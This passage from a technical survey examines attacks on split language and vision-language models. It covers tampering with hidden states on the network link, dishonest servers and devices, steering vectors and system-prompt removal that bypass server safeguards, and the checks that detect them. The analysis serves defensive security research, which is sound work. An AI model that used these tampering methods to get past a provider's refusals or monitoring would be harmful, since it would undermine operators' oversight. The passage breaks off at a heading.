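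*LLM-Attack Suite* (Politis and Pappas, 2026) provides software for testing attacks of this kind. Its main attacker only watches the traffic, but two of its 64 modules implement an active server, which alters the tensors or updates it returns so that the client leaks more. The table lists their results alongside those for related attacks.

| Test | What the server alters | Result | Shown for |
|---|---|---|---|
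| Active-cloud module | Returned tensors or updates | More leakage than with an honest server, in a synthetic test | No real model; training or inference not stated |
| Malicious-server module | The computation in its own layers | Returned gradients easier to decode than honest ones, in a synthetic test | Training only |
| Pasquini and colleagues' attack | Returned gradients | Reconstruction of private training data | Training only |
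| GPT-2 experiment in the suite | Nothing (the attacker only watches) | Gradients raised the share of tokens recovered from 94.20% to 97.38% | Training only |

The suite lists both active modules as able to run in training and inference, but Politis and Pappas explain that this list describes what the software can do. According to their validation records, they checked both modules only on synthetic cases, which are small artificial set-ups built to contain the effect being tested. They also require evidence from a real model or deployment for any claim about deployed systems. The suite therefore doesn't show that an active server can get more text out of a real language model at inference.

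The GPT-2 experiment measures how much an onlooker learns from the gradients, which are not available at inference. Using the gradients raised the share of tokens recovered by about three percentage points. Because small differences in accuracy build up over a passage, the share of 32-token passages recovered without error rose from 13.71% to 37.77%. If errors were independent, the two token rates would give about 15% and 43%.

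At inference, a dishonest server could probably get more private material most directly through the software on the device. If an assistant can open files or a calendar, a server that controls the reply can make the model output a request to open one. The app would then run the contents through the first layers and send the hidden states to the server, which might be able to invert them. No known published experiment has tested this on a split model. An ordinary provider with the same access would receive the contents as plain text, so the server would gain only the information that the split was meant to hide. Asking the user for permission before opening a file would protect against both the dishonest server and the ordinary provider.

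## Interference on the connection between device and server

An attacker on the connection can act only on traffic between the device and the server, and working encryption lets them do little more than delay or block it. Nearly all research on altering hidden states in transit assumes that this protection is missing. The results show how much harm an altered message does, but give little evidence of how often an attacker could alter one.

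### Split image classifiers

The early work concerns image classifiers. *Adversarial Attacks to Latent Representations of Distributed Neural Networks in Split Computing* (Zhang, Abdi and colleagues, 2023) considers a classifier split between a phone and a server, connected by an insecure network. The attacker intercepts the hidden values that the phone sends, adds small changes without being noticed, and forwards the altered values so that the server misidentifies the object. No change may exceed a limit, ε. Research on altered photographs uses the same rule, because a small enough change to a pixel is invisible.

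One paper argues that cutting the network at a deeper layer and sending a smaller representation each make a split language model harder to attack. The argument uses mutual information, which measures in bits how much one quantity reveals about another. A system counts as robust if the hidden values T still reveal a lot about the correct label Y after the attack.

On the depth of the cut, their theorem compares an attack on the picture with an attack on the hidden values that causes the same distortion, and concludes that the second leaves more information about the label. But the two distortions are measured from different starting points. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a picture carries 3 bits about its label. One attacker alters the hidden values so that 1 bit is left, a distortion of 2. Another alters the picture so that it carries only 2 bits, and the phone's layers then lose both.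 The theorem also gives this attack a distortion of 2, because it counts only the loss after the picture is altered and leaves out the bit the attacker had already destroyed. The attack on the picture comes out stronger largely because of that uncounted bit. The same reasoning, applied to two hidden layers instead of a picture and a layer, gives the claim that deeper cuts are safer.

For size, they write the information that survives an attack as

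I(Y; T_adv) = I*(Y; T) − O(|T||Y|/√n),

where I* is the most that the layer could reveal about the label, |T| and |Y| are the numbers of possible representations and labels, and n is the number of data points. Shrinking the representation reduces the second term, which is the part an attacker can exploit. Shrinking it too far also reduces the first, because the network throws away information it needs. The second term comes from a bound on the error in estimating information from a limited sample, and Zhang, Abdi and colleagues assume that an attack pushes the network to the bottom of that range.

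The experiments are better evidence than the theorems. They used 1,000 ImageNet photographs that the networks classified correctly, and six architectures: VGG16, ResNet50 and ResNet152, each with and without a bottleneck, an extra layer that compresses the hidden values before the phone sends them. Four of the ten attacks used gradients and so needed access to the whole network, three used only the server's scores, and three used only its final label. At equal ε, attacks on hidden values succeeded less often than attacks on pixels. The table gives the share of photographs that two of the networks misclassified under a gradient attack called PGD, for each place the attacker made the change.

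| Network and limit | Pixels | After block 1 | After block 3 | After block 5 (the last) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, ε = 0.003 | 98.8% | 50.3% | 22.3% | 6.5% |
| VGG16, ε = 0.015 | 99.9% | 98.5% | 93.5% | 35.2% |
| ResNet152, ε = 0.003 | 88.1% | 65.5% | 43.1% | 1.6% |
| ResNet152, ε = 0.015 | 99.4% | 99.1% | 98.5% | 7.3% |

At the larger limit, splitting the model after any of the first three blocks gave almost no protection against PGD. Only splitting after the last block protected against it, and the phone then runs every block that extracts features, leaving the server little to do. Attacks that don't use gradients were less effective against hidden values than against pixels. On ResNet152 at the larger limit, the Square Attack, which uses only the model's output scores, succeeded on 94.7% of photographs when it changed the pixels, 21.9% when it changed the hidden values after block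 3, and 0.7% when it changed those after the last block.

The results for size also fit the predicted trade-off. A bottleneck with 12 channels cut ResNet152's accuracy only from 78.31% to 77.47% and made attacks less successful. Reducing it to 3 channels lowered accuracy to 70.01%, gave no further protection, and in most tests made the network easier to attack. Using fewer bits for each number, without a bottleneck, helped much less, so the benefit seems to come from sending fewer numbers rather than fewer bytes.

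### Comparing a change in pixels with a change in hidden values

All of these comparisons hold ε fixed, but the same ε can be a large or small change depending on the range of the values. A pixel's brightness runs from 0 to 1, so a limit of 0.003 is less than one step of an ordinary 8-bit image. Zhang, Abdi and colleagues point out that hidden values are bounded only by the computer's number format and differ from model to model.

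Suppose a layer outputs (0.2, 0.1), and the next step multiplies these numbers by the weights 10 and −10 and adds the results, giving 1. In a second network, the layer's outputs are always ten times as large and the weights are 1 and −1, so it computes the same result for every input. For the same input, its layer outputs (2, 1). An attacker who may change each number by up to 0.05 can turn (0.2, 0.1) into (0.15, 0.15), which lowers the first network's result to 0. The same attacker can lower the second network's result only to 0.9, by turning (2, 1) into (1.95, 1.05). By the ε test, the second network is ten times as robust, although it differs from the first only in the units of its hidden states.

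Layers of one network can differ in scale in the same way, so part of the apparent advantage of a deep cut may come from larger hidden values. Nikolaou and colleagues found that the smallest gap between two prompts in Llama 3.1 8B was hundreds of times wider after the last layer than after the first, so the same shift can be relatively large early on and tiny at the end. Stating each change as a fraction of the typical size of the values at that layer would be fairer.

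The reason for limiting the size of the change is also weaker here, because nobody looks at hidden values and so a change doesn't have to be invisible to a person. Zhang, Abdi and colleagues defend the limit as a worst-case starting point that researchers also use in other fields where no person inspects the data. But an attacker on the link who can change every number by a little can usually change them by a lot, unless the server has a test that large changes would fail.

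### Replacing the values outright

Yousefi and Debroy (2026), in *Noise-Aware Misclassification Attack Detection in Collaborative DNN Inference*, tested an attacker who replaces the whole message. The attacker knows neither the network nor where it is split, and at first only records traffic. The attacker uses the recordings to train an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress a set of hidden values into a short code and rebuild the values from it. When a new message arrives, the attacker compresses it, blends its code with another, rebuilds a full set of values from the blend and sends that to the server. A number from 0 to 1 sets how far the blend moves from the original.

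The attack often succeeded, apparently in part because the autoencoder's imperfect copy of the original values was enough to disrupt the server's output. With the blend set to zero, the attacker sends only that copy, and the recorded success rate was still 77% for VGG19 cut after layer 12 and 83% for AlexNet cut after layer 3.

Yousefi and Debroy conclude that deeper cuts are easier to attack, the reverse of the 2023 finding, but their figures for VGG19 are mixed. In the weak version of the attack, with a blend of 0.2, the success rate fell from 83% with the cut after layer 12 to 49% with the cut after layer 20, while the server's average confidence rose from 42% to 83%. The higher confidence makes sense if late hidden values already hold most of the answer, because an attacker who swaps in plausible late values is then close to giving the server a finished answer about a different picture.

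Random interference did far less harm than a deliberate change. Yousefi and Debroy added bursts of noise to VGG19's hidden values. When 30% of messages were affected and each number in those messages had a 10% chance of being hit, accuracy fell by only 0.57 percentage points. With half the messages affected, a 15% chance and stronger noise, it fell by 8.29 points.

Both studies concern classifiers that give one label per picture. No comparable experiment has varied the depth of the cut in a language model while the connection was under attack, so it is unclear whether the advice to cut late for robustness applies to language models. A late cut may also help a dishonest user get around the model's refusals.

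### Altering image tokens on the way to the server

The closest experiment to a split language model uses models that answer questions about images. In *Vision Token Manipulation Attacks on Cloud-Edge Inference of Large Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) put the image encoder on the device and the whole language model on the server. The encoder turns a picture into a series of vectors called vision tokens, each the same length as the language model's embeddings. The device sends these to the server with the user's question, which stays as text and contains placeholders where the image belongs. The server embeds the question, replaces the placeholders with the vision tokens and generates the reply.

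The attacker sits on the connection and has no access to the model on either side. They must keep the number and length of the vectors the same, because the server would reject anything else, and in the main tests they may alter only 10% of them. The study compares four ways of altering the selected tokens:

- **Permuting** moves each one to another selected position and leaves its values alone.
- **Zeroing** replaces every number in it with 0.
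- **Adding noise** adds a random number to each entry, scaled to the length of the token.
- **Flipping signs** turns every positive number negative and the reverse, so that (3, −4) becomes (−3, 4).

Flipping a token reverses its direction but keeps its length, so the token moves a distance of twice its length.

The formula Zhang, Hu and colleagues give for their noise makes it much longer than the token, although they describe it as consistent with the token's own scale. The formula multiplies the token's length by an independent random draw for each entry, so the noise's length grows with the square root of the number of entries. The message size for their smallest model implies about 2,000 numbers per token, which makes the noise roughly 45 times as long as the token. If the experiments followed the formula, noise moved tokens more than 20 times as far as sign flipping did, yet did less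 damage on most models. How far an attack moves a token is therefore a poor guide to how much damage it does, even within one layer. Perhaps this is because a long random vector is nearly at right angles to the directions the model uses, while sign flipping exactly reverses the token's direction.

### Choosing which tokens to alter

In the simplest version of each attack, the attacker picks tokens at random. The study also includes a method for choosing influential tokens without access to the model. The attacker roughly approximates attention using only the intercepted tokens, with each token serving as its own query, key and value: Attn(V) = softmax(VVᵀ/√d)V, where V holds all the image tokens and d is the length of each.

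Each token gets a weight from 0 (no flip) to 1 (a full flip). The method starts with equal weights and adjusts them over 30 steps to make the imitation's output differ as much as possible from the output for the original tokens. This would almost always favor tokens with long vectors, so the method subtracts a penalty for choosing them, because the real model rescales vectors before using them and this weakens changes that rely on length. Finally, the method fully flips the tokens with the highest weights, up to the 10% limit.

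Choosing which tokens to flip usually did only slightly more harm than flipping random ones, and in a few cases it did slightly less. On OCRBench, a test of reading text in images, the score of Qwen2.5-VL-3B fell from 78.90% to 35.70% when the attacker flipped random tokens, to 34.60% when the attacker chose them using the attention imitation alone, and to 30.50% when the penalty was added.

### Results with a tenth of the tokens changed

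The table shows accuracy on MMBench, a general test of following instructions about images. Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3.5 are families of vision-language models, and the number after the family name is the model's size in billions of parameters.

| Model | No attack | Permuted | Zeroed | Noise | Flipped, random tokens | Flipped, chosen tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 76.54 | 76.39 | 74.14 | 49.77 | 2.01 | 0.00 |
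| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 79.87 | 79.56 | 24.69 | 62.46 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 88.39 | 87.77 | 88.31 | 32.43 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 81.03 | 79.56 | 80.03 | 78.25 | 27.24 | 25.00 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 83.20 | 81.03 | 81.42 | 80.11 | 79.72 | 80.01 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 86.99 | 85.75 | 86.53 | 86.15 | 86.46 | 86.22 |

Flipping signs in the hidden states ruined the Qwen models' performance but barely affected the two larger InternVL models. Zhang, Hu and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from architecture and from how each family combines images with text, but they didn't test this. Size alone doesn't explain it, since the largest Qwen model did as badly as the smallest.

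HallusionBench, another of the four tests, asks yes-or-no questions, so a model that guesses should get about half of them right. After sign flipping, the three Qwen models scored between 0.00% and 0.11%. A model giving definite answers would have to distinguish right answers from wrong ones to score that low, so the replies were probably not usable answers at all.

Sign flipping also did more damage than removing the picture. When Zhang, Hu and colleagues zeroed every image token, Qwen2.5-VL-72B still scored 46.37% on HallusionBench, about what guessing would get. Flipping a tenth of the tokens reduced the score to 0.11%. The flipped vectors must have disrupted how the model handled the whole input, including the question, which the attacker had not changed.

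InternVL3.5-38B was less secure than the MMBench row suggests. On HallusionBench, flipping random tokens lowered its score by 1.67 points, but flipping chosen tokens lowered it from 75.07% to 52.31%, close to the 54.26% it scored with every token zeroed.

### Larger shares

Zhang, Hu and colleagues also raised the share of altered tokens in steps to 100%, choosing them at random. These are some of the MMBench results:

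| Model and change | 10% | 50% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, flipped | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, zeroed | 88.31 | 81.81 | 70.89 | 13.31 |
| InternVL3.5-38B, flipped | 86.46 | 74.85 | 47.75 | 10.60 |
| InternVL3.5-38B, noise | 86.15 | 84.37 | 68.96 | 16.18 |

Qwen2.5-VL-72B could answer most questions with 90% of the image tokens missing, so the tokens carry much of the same information. InternVL's resistance to flipping fell steadily as more tokens changed and disappeared once all of them had changed.

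InternVL was more robust than Qwen to changes in token values but less robust to large changes in token order. With all the tokens shuffled, Qwen2.5-VL-72B still scored 78.70% on OCRBench, down from 84.00%, while InternVL3.5-38B fell from 86.60% to 26.40%. Possibly Qwen's encoder stores more of each token's position in the token itself, and InternVL relies more on the order in which tokens arrive.

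An attacker who can alter a tenth of the tokens can normally alter all of them, so the 10% limit represents an attempt to avoid detection. Nothing inspects the tokens in the system the study describes, so the limit protects nobody there, but it would matter if the server tested incoming vectors.

### Delay

A message of 1,225 image tokens is about 4.8 MB. Zhang, Hu and colleagues put its transmission time at 6,095 milliseconds over 4G and 1,738 over 5G. Choosing which tokens to attack took 36.27 milliseconds, and flipping random tokens took as little as 0.06 milliseconds. They conclude that the attack adds negligible delay.

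That is right for random flipping, which an attacker can do as the data streams past. But choosing the tokens requires comparing all of them first, so the attacker has to hold the message until the last token arrives and then send it on. This might add little delay over a fast onward connection, for example from a compromised router. Over a second 5G link of the same speed, it would add about 1.7 seconds, nearly doubling the wait. The 36-millisecond figure also comes from work on a computing cluster, and the time might be longer on portable equipment.

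### What the attacker could have done instead

The attack makes answers worse without steering them towards a particular output, so it wouldn't help an attacker who wants a user to believe that a forged banknote is genuine. On the Qwen models, the user would probably see a broken reply, much as if the attacker had cut the connection. The results on the smallest InternVL model may be more worrying, because a model that still gets a quarter of its answers right may also be giving wrong answers that look normal. The study doesn't show whether this happens, because accuracy scores don't distinguish a plausible wrong answer from gibberish.

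The same message carries the user's question as text. Zhang, Hu and colleagues assume that the attacker leaves this text alone because altered text is easier to detect. A filter might recognise an inserted instruction, but it is less likely to catch one ordinary question substituted for another, since the server has no record of what the user typed. The attacker could change "Is this mushroom safe to eat?" to "Is this mushroom common?" and the user would get a sensible reply to the altered question.

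In this design, as in any two-part split, the server returns plain text tokens. If they come back over the same unprotected connection, an attacker can rewrite them more easily than the hidden states. Altering the hidden states therefore matters only if the reply is protected and the upload is not, or if the attacker can tamper only with the upload.

An attacker who can run the device's encoder could also encode a different photograph and send its tokens in place of the originals. This is possible with the Qwen2.5-VL models because their weights are open. The server would receive vectors produced from a real picture, and its reply would describe that picture. The study doesn't cover this attack because its attacker has no access to the model. The attacker would gain no more than they could by swapping the image file sent to an unprotected service that accepts ordinary photographs.

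| Protection on the connection | What a link attacker can do to an ordinary chat | What they can do to a split model |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticated encryption, with sound keys | Delay it or cut it off | The same |
| None, and the attacker lacks the device's layers | Read and rewrite both question and reply | Damage the hidden states, and in the two-part split read and rewrite the reply |
| None, and the attacker has the device's layers | Read and rewrite both question and reply | Probably the same, by inverting the hidden states and computing new ones |

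An attacker on an unprotected connection can tamper less effectively with a split language model than with an ordinary chat, at least if the device's layers are private, because hidden states are harder to edit meaningfully than text. The vision-language design loses this advantage for the question, which it sends as text.

### How authenticated encryption stops the attack

Encryption keeps an attacker on the connection from reading the hidden states, but the receiver needs authentication to detect changes to them. Many common ciphers combine the message with a stream of secret bits, so flipping a bit of the encrypted message flips the same bit of the decrypted one. Because the usual 16-bit number format stores the sign in a single bit, an attacker who knew the layout of the message could flip the signs of the hidden states of chosen tokens without being able to read them.

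Authenticated encryption lets the receiver detect altered messages. The sender computes a short tag, usually 16 bytes, from the secret key and every bit of the encrypted message, and sends it with the message. The receiver recomputes the tag and discards the message if the two tags differ. Someone without the key has no practical way to produce a valid tag for an altered message.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Privacy Aware Edge Cloud Collaborative Inference for Large Language Models*, use AES-GCM, a standard authenticated encryption scheme, in a prototype that splits a model of about 7 billion parameters between a device and a server. They consider network attackers who can observe, replay or modify packets but don't have the keys. The authentication tag also covers data about the session, the block and the cache settings, so an attacker can't attach valid hidden states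 to different instructions. If a block fails the check, the sender transmits it again, so an attacker can still slow the conversation by forcing repeats, as they could in any encrypted chat.

The protection added little time or data. For a service that sends only text, encrypting the traffic raised the time per token from 239.1 to 249.3 milliseconds with one type of device and by about 12 milliseconds with the two others, an increase of 4% to 5%. That looks high for encrypting a few bytes, and most of it probably comes from other parts of the prototype. The split version was not timed without encryption. The tag adds 16 bytes to each hidden state, which takes up 4 KB after rounding to 8 bits.

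Li, Liu and colleagues note that the guarantee depends on handling keys and nonces correctly. A nonce is a number that the sender must never use twice with the same key, because in AES-GCM a repeat can let an attacker forge tags. In two of the prototype's three modes, the system assigns nonces "by session and message type". If every message of one type in a session got the same nonce, the protection against tampering would fail. Including a message counter in the nonce would prevent this, but it is unclear from the description whether the prototype does so. A developer would do better to rely on the encryption built into ordinary web connections, which manages nonces automatically.

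Authenticated encryption does not stop a dishonest device or server from tampering with hidden states, because each holds the key and can compute a valid tag for any state it sends.

### Where the protection may be missing

Data sent over the internet is normally protected against tampering. *Man-in-the-Middle Attacks against Machine Learning Classifiers via Malicious Generative Models* (2019) examined Google's image-recognition service and found that changing the data in transit would be difficult, because the service encrypted it and the routers along the way were protected. The paper's attack therefore alters the image on the user's own machine, before encryption. An ordinary secure web connection to a split model would similarly lead attackers to target the app and its libraries.

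Research papers often describe the connection in split models as unprotected. *The Vision Encoder as a Privacy Boundary* (2026) describes split deployments as sending visual tokens "in the clear", and Yousefi and Debroy write that the exchange often uses unsecured wireless links. Neither paper names a deployed system. These statements describe the conditions the attacks require and aren't findings about products.

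The most likely gaps are in places where engineers didn't expect strangers, such as the links between machines in vLLM and llama.cpp. A hobbyist who connects a phone and a desktop over shared Wi-Fi using this software could expose the hidden states to anyone else on the network. Encrypting the connection also protects data only in transit. *The Vision Encoder as a Privacy Boundary* points out that serving software stores visual tokens in caches and logs, often with weaker access controls than the model's output. The paper warns that someone could read these tokens, but a person able to write to such a cache could also alter them.

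### Features sent as analogue signals

Some wireless designs have no exact bits to authenticate. An ordinary radio link turns data into bits, protects them with an error-correcting code and recovers them exactly at the other end. In deep joint source-channel coding, or DeepJSCC, a neural network turns the input directly into the strengths and phases of radio signals, and a second network interprets the received signal. DeepJSCC's advantage is that quality declines gradually as the signal weakens, whereas an ordinary link works well and then suddenly fails. *Semantic Split Inference for Remote Modulation Recognition* (2026) applies DeepJSCC to a split classifier of radio signals, and *Adversary-Aware Private Inference over Wireless Channels* (2025) applies it to a device that sends a feature vector to a server.

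A standard authentication tag can't directly protect a signal whose received numbers always differ slightly from those sent, because the tag rejects a message if even one bit is different.

*Distributed On-Device LLM Inference With Over-the-Air Computation* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) proposes dividing each layer's weights among several devices, whose partial results have to be added together. The devices transmit at the same time, and their radio signals add together in the air. If three devices send 2, 5 and −1, the receiver picks up 6, plus some noise. An outsider who transmits a 4 at the same moment changes the result to 10, and nothing in the signal shows that a fourth sender took part. *AirMoE* (2026) uses the same principle for models whose layers contain many specialised parts spread over different devices, and acknowledges that uncoded analogue transmission is vulnerable to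 fading and interference.

Other researchers treat outside attackers as a real threat. Nordlund, Chen and Larsson (*Detecting Active Attacks in Over-the-Air Computation using Dummy Samples*, 2023) consider an external transmitter that sends random or misleading data to change the total, and propose detecting it using a secret shared by the legitimate parties. Nordlund, Maßny and Wachter-Zeh (*Secure Over-the-Air Computation Against Multiple Eavesdroppers using Correlated Artificial Noise*, 2025) add that the lack of coding exposes the result to eavesdroppers. Fallahreyhani and Azmi (*TwinViT-DeepJSCC*, 2026) design an image transmitter and receiver to withstand attackers who manipulate the transmitted symbols.

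It is less clear how easily anyone could carry out such an attack. In *DeepGuard*, Chi, He and colleagues (2025) reviewed active attacks on DeepJSCC and found that most existed only in simulation. A real attacker struggles to choose the right transmitting power because they don't know how strong the legitimate signal is at the receiver. Chi and colleagues also report that adding encryption to these systems tends to increase computing time or reduce signal quality.

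There is also evidence that learned analogue transmission can be harder to disrupt than the ordinary kind. Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Unanticipated Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Communication*, gave an attacker full knowledge of both systems and measured the power needed to cause a set amount of distortion in the received data. The learned system required up to 14 to 16 times as much. Their explanation is that training with noise makes the receiving network smooth, so that a small change in the signal causes only a small change in the output. If G is the largest factor by which the network can magnify a change, D₀ the distortion without an attack and D the distortion the attacker wants, the power required is at least

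(√D − √D₀)² / G².

Halving G therefore quadruples the minimum power the attacker needs. With D₀ = 1 and D = 9, that minimum is 1 when G = 2 and 4 when G = 1.

The comparison measures how much power it takes to spoil a transmission, not how easily an attacker could change one without being noticed. An ordinary digital link with authenticated encryption is better at catching such changes, because the receiver discards an altered message and requests it again. An analogue receiver has to accept numbers that are slightly off, because they always are, so it also accepts deliberate changes of about the same size as the usual noise. Noise-tolerant encryption would still let these changes through, and could only make it harder for the attacker to know which would do the most harm.

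## How each side can check the hidden states it receives

Authenticated encryption prevents an attacker on the connection from altering hidden states undetected. It usually adds only 16 bytes to each message, and an ordinary processor can encrypt an 8 KB hidden state in microseconds. It doesn't protect against tampering by the device or server, because both hold the key. To detect that, the receiver has to examine the hidden states themselves or find out how the sender computed them.

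### Limits on shape, values and length

The checks that need the least computation are done on one vector at a time. The server can check that it has received the agreed number of states, each with the agreed number of entries, and reject any that contain infinities or invalid numbers. It can also limit the size of each entry and the vector's norm, or overall length. These checks take a few thousand operations per state, compared with the billions that the model's layers need.

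These limits stop malformed input and crude damage. A norm limit would have caught two of the four changes that Zhang, Hu and colleagues made to image tokens: zeroing them, and adding noise with about 45 times their norm. It would have missed shuffling and sign flipping, which don't change a token's norm. Sign flipping did by far the most damage to the Qwen models.

A steering vector would often pass a norm limit too. Suppose honest states have a length of about 100, and a device adds a vector of length 10 at right angles to one of them. The new length is √(100² + 10²), or about 100.5, which is hard to distinguish from normal variation.

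The server should also limit the instructions that arrive with the states. In Cunningham's protocol the device supplies the attention mask and can cut back the server's cache, and an honest device doesn't need that much control. *A Federated Splitting Framework for LLMs* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a U-shaped design called FL-LLaMA, in which the device and server keep matching caches so that each can generate data locally instead of receiving it from the other. The design is meant to save bandwidth, but if the server builds the mask itself, the device can't falsify it. The server can also refuse to cut the cache by more than the latest batch of drafted tokens, because a device that drafts tokens ahead never needs to discard more than that.

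### Comparison with ordinary states

A vector can have normal entries and a normal length and still be one that no honest device would send. Suppose two numbers in the states from honest devices nearly always agree, as in (3, 3) or (−2, −2). The vector (3, −3) would pass any limit on size but break the pattern. A server can learn such patterns by running ordinary text through a copy of the device's layers, then measure how far each incoming state departs from them.

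A server could notice that a device is running the wrong first layers by identifying which model the hidden states came from. Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence for this in *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, although they study how to read users' prompts rather than how to catch tampering. They found that hidden states from different base models form clearly separate clusters, and they trained one autoencoder per known model to identify which model a batch of states came from. This method would be much less likely to catch lightly retrained layers, because states from fine-tuned models stay close to those of the original.

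False alarms are a problem because each conversation contains so many states. If a test wrongly flags one honest state in 1,000, an honest conversation of 1,299 states will trigger 1.3 false alarms on average, and about 73% of such conversations will trigger at least one if the errors are independent. The server would have to loosen the test, which lets more tampering through, or judge the conversation as a whole. Honest text in rare languages or with odd formatting would also look suspicious.

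The server can apply the same kind of test to the deeper layers it runs itself. Dong and colleagues cite research that uses internal states to detect jailbreaks, backdoors and factual errors. The device can influence those layers only through what it sends, but nobody appears to have measured how well this would work against a dishonest device.

### Recovering the text and recomputing the states

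A stricter check asks whether any text could have produced the states. The server needs an exact copy of the device's layers, and proceeds as follows:

1. It receives one hidden state for each prompt token.
2. It recovers the text, for example with SipIt, which tests candidate tokens one position at a time.
3. It runs the recovered tokens through its copy of the device's layers.
4. It compares each result with the state it received, and refuses the request if any distance exceeds a set tolerance.
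5. It checks the recovered text as an ordinary chat service would, with an input filter and a test that the system prompt is intact.
6. For each token of the reply, it computes what the device should send next and compares again. In the two-part split it already knows the token, because it chose it.

Hidden states altered by a steering vector should fail step 4, even though the text recovered from them is usually the user's own innocent request. If a device removes the system prompt, its states pass step 4, because some prompt can produce them, but fail step 5. A device that embeds a different reply token from the one the server sent fails step 6.

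An algorithm that recovers prompts from hidden states typically picks the nearest candidate when none matches a received state, and continues. The only change needed to use it as a check is to treat the lack of a match as evidence of tampering.

### How accurately a server can recover the text

The check works only if the server recovers an honest user's tokens exactly. One wrong token changes the recomputed states from that point on, so the server would refuse a legitimate request.

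Thomas, Zahran and colleagues (2025), in *An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs*, recovered prompts token by token from the hidden states of Gemma-2-2B-IT and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They tested 1,000 prompts of up to 50 tokens, using the states after layers 1, 6, 11, 16, 21 and 26. They recovered every Gemma prompt exactly at every layer. On Llama, they recovered 100% of prompts exactly up to layer 16, 99.9% at layer 21 and 99.7% at layer 26. Most failures involved line breaks, hyphens or accidentally repeated words, where the search accepted a wrong token that was close enough before it reached the right one. Searching the whole vocabulary would avoid this but take longer. In smaller tests, they recovered prompts of more than 200 tokens nearly as well.

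*Hidden No More* (Thomas, Zahran and colleagues, 2025), a conference paper by the same team, also reports that the attack achieves nearly perfect recovery on several open-weight models and still works against defences that shuffle the states or add noise.

Dong and colleagues had less success at exact recovery. Their first method searches for unconstrained embeddings and rounds them to tokens, as Fan and Wang's attack does. This method becomes unstable in deeper layers, so their second method builds each embedding as a weighted sum of about 4,000 fixed directions and adjusts only the weights in that sum. The table shows results on Llama-2-7B-chat, which has 32 layers, for 479 prompts of up to 63 tokens. The F1 score runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of recovered tokens that are right with the share of original tokens found.

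| States taken after layer | Method | Prompts recovered exactly | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Free embeddings | 52.6% | 88.2 |
| 8 | Free embeddings | 6.1% | 87.9 |
| 8 | Fixed directions | 48.2% | 82.6 |
| 16 | Fixed directions | 31.7% | 69.1 |
| 24 | Fixed directions | 27.4% | 75.3 |
| 32 | Fixed directions | 4.0% | 56.0 |

Most of these results would be good enough for an eavesdropper but are far too inaccurate for a check. The same is true of Dong and colleagues' recovery of a 4,112-token medical prompt from the middle layer of Llama 3 8B, which had an F1 of 86.9. At layer 8, the free-embedding method got most tokens right, but a check based on it would have rejected 94% of honest users.

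Fan and Wang's ActInv attack reached an average precision of 95.7% to 100% on Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 30 billion parameters and Falcon3 models with 1 to 10 billion. On medical questions averaging 112 tokens, precision was 98.86% for the 7-billion-parameter Falcon model. If errors were independent, only about 28% of questions of that length would be recovered without a mistake.

A server could first search for the whole prompt at once, as ActInv does, then recompute the hidden states from the result and compare them with the ones it received. Each state depends only on its own token and earlier ones, so the first mismatch marks the first wrong token. The server could then search for a token to replace it, and would refuse the request if none fits.

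### What the check costs

Thomas and colleagues needed about two minutes for a 50-token prompt, even after using a language model to guess likely tokens, which cut the candidates to an average of about 100 per position. At that rate, a 1,000-token prompt would take about 40 minutes, and probably longer because each candidate has to attend to more text. Xie and colleagues' HAT system starts replying in under half a second.

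ActInv runs 2,000 steps. With two of 32 layers on the device, each forward and backward step takes roughly as much computation as running six layers, so the whole search takes about 375 times as much as processing the prompt once. Fan and Wang calculate that their method is still faster than SipIt, by a factor that grows with prompt length. They assume that SipIt reprocesses all earlier tokens for every candidate. Thomas and colleagues avoid much of this work by storing keys and values for the tokens already found, which would remove most of the speed advantage.

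A server could therefore run this check only afterwards, on a sample of requests, and close the accounts of users it catches. If it checked 5% of requests, a user who tampered with 60 of them would have about a 5% chance of avoiding detection, but a user who needed only one harmful reply would avoid it 95% of the time.

The check takes much less computation if the device also sends its tokens, because the server then doesn't have to recover them. It only has to run the device's layers, about 6% of the model in this example. Recovering the tokens is also easy when the model is cut right after the embedding table.

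### Rounding and the tolerance

Two honest machines rarely compute exactly the same hidden states. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the result. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 leaves it there, whereas 4 + 4 = 8 and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. Graphics processors add numbers in whatever order their parallel threads finish. Thomas and colleagues also list differences in hardware, random seeds, software settings and leftover memory contents as causes.

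They therefore accepted a candidate if the sum of the absolute differences between its state and the received one was below a threshold. They tuned this threshold for each layer on 50 separate prompts. Recovering text only requires a threshold large enough to allow for rounding errors and small enough to tell tokens apart, but stopping tampering also requires one small enough to reject any harmful change. Shi and colleagues found that deviations as small as normal rounding differences can ruin a model's answers, and that checks often fail to identify who caused the deviations.

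A server that has recovered the text can avoid this problem by discarding the device's states and continuing from the ones it computed itself. A small change within the tolerance would then not affect the reply. But the device's computation would only serve to convey text that it could have sent directly.

### The check undoes the privacy of the split

A server that can run this check can read everything the user writes, so hospitals and law firms that split a model to keep text away from a cloud provider could not accept it. A defence that prevents the server from recovering the text also prevents the check. *Hidden No More* proposes such a defence, called Cascade, which divides the positions of the text among several parties so that no single party receives enough states to recover the prompt, which it would need to recompute the states.

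If the user has retrained the device's layers, the server has no exact copy of them and can't recompute the states closely enough to detect tampering. The server could still read most of a prompt, so the user can lose privacy anyway. Dong and colleagues show that someone who can collect states for texts of their own choosing can train a model to translate states back into text. Their method reached an F1 of 81.6 on prompts of about 1,000 tokens.

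Hardware that the server's operator can't look into could recover the text, run the check and then delete the text. But a user who trusts that hardware could send it the text directly, and would need a split only to save the server a little work. A vendor that splits a model to protect its weights, and doesn't promise privacy, doesn't have to choose between privacy and checking, so asking for the text is the obvious choice.

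### Honest devices that add noise

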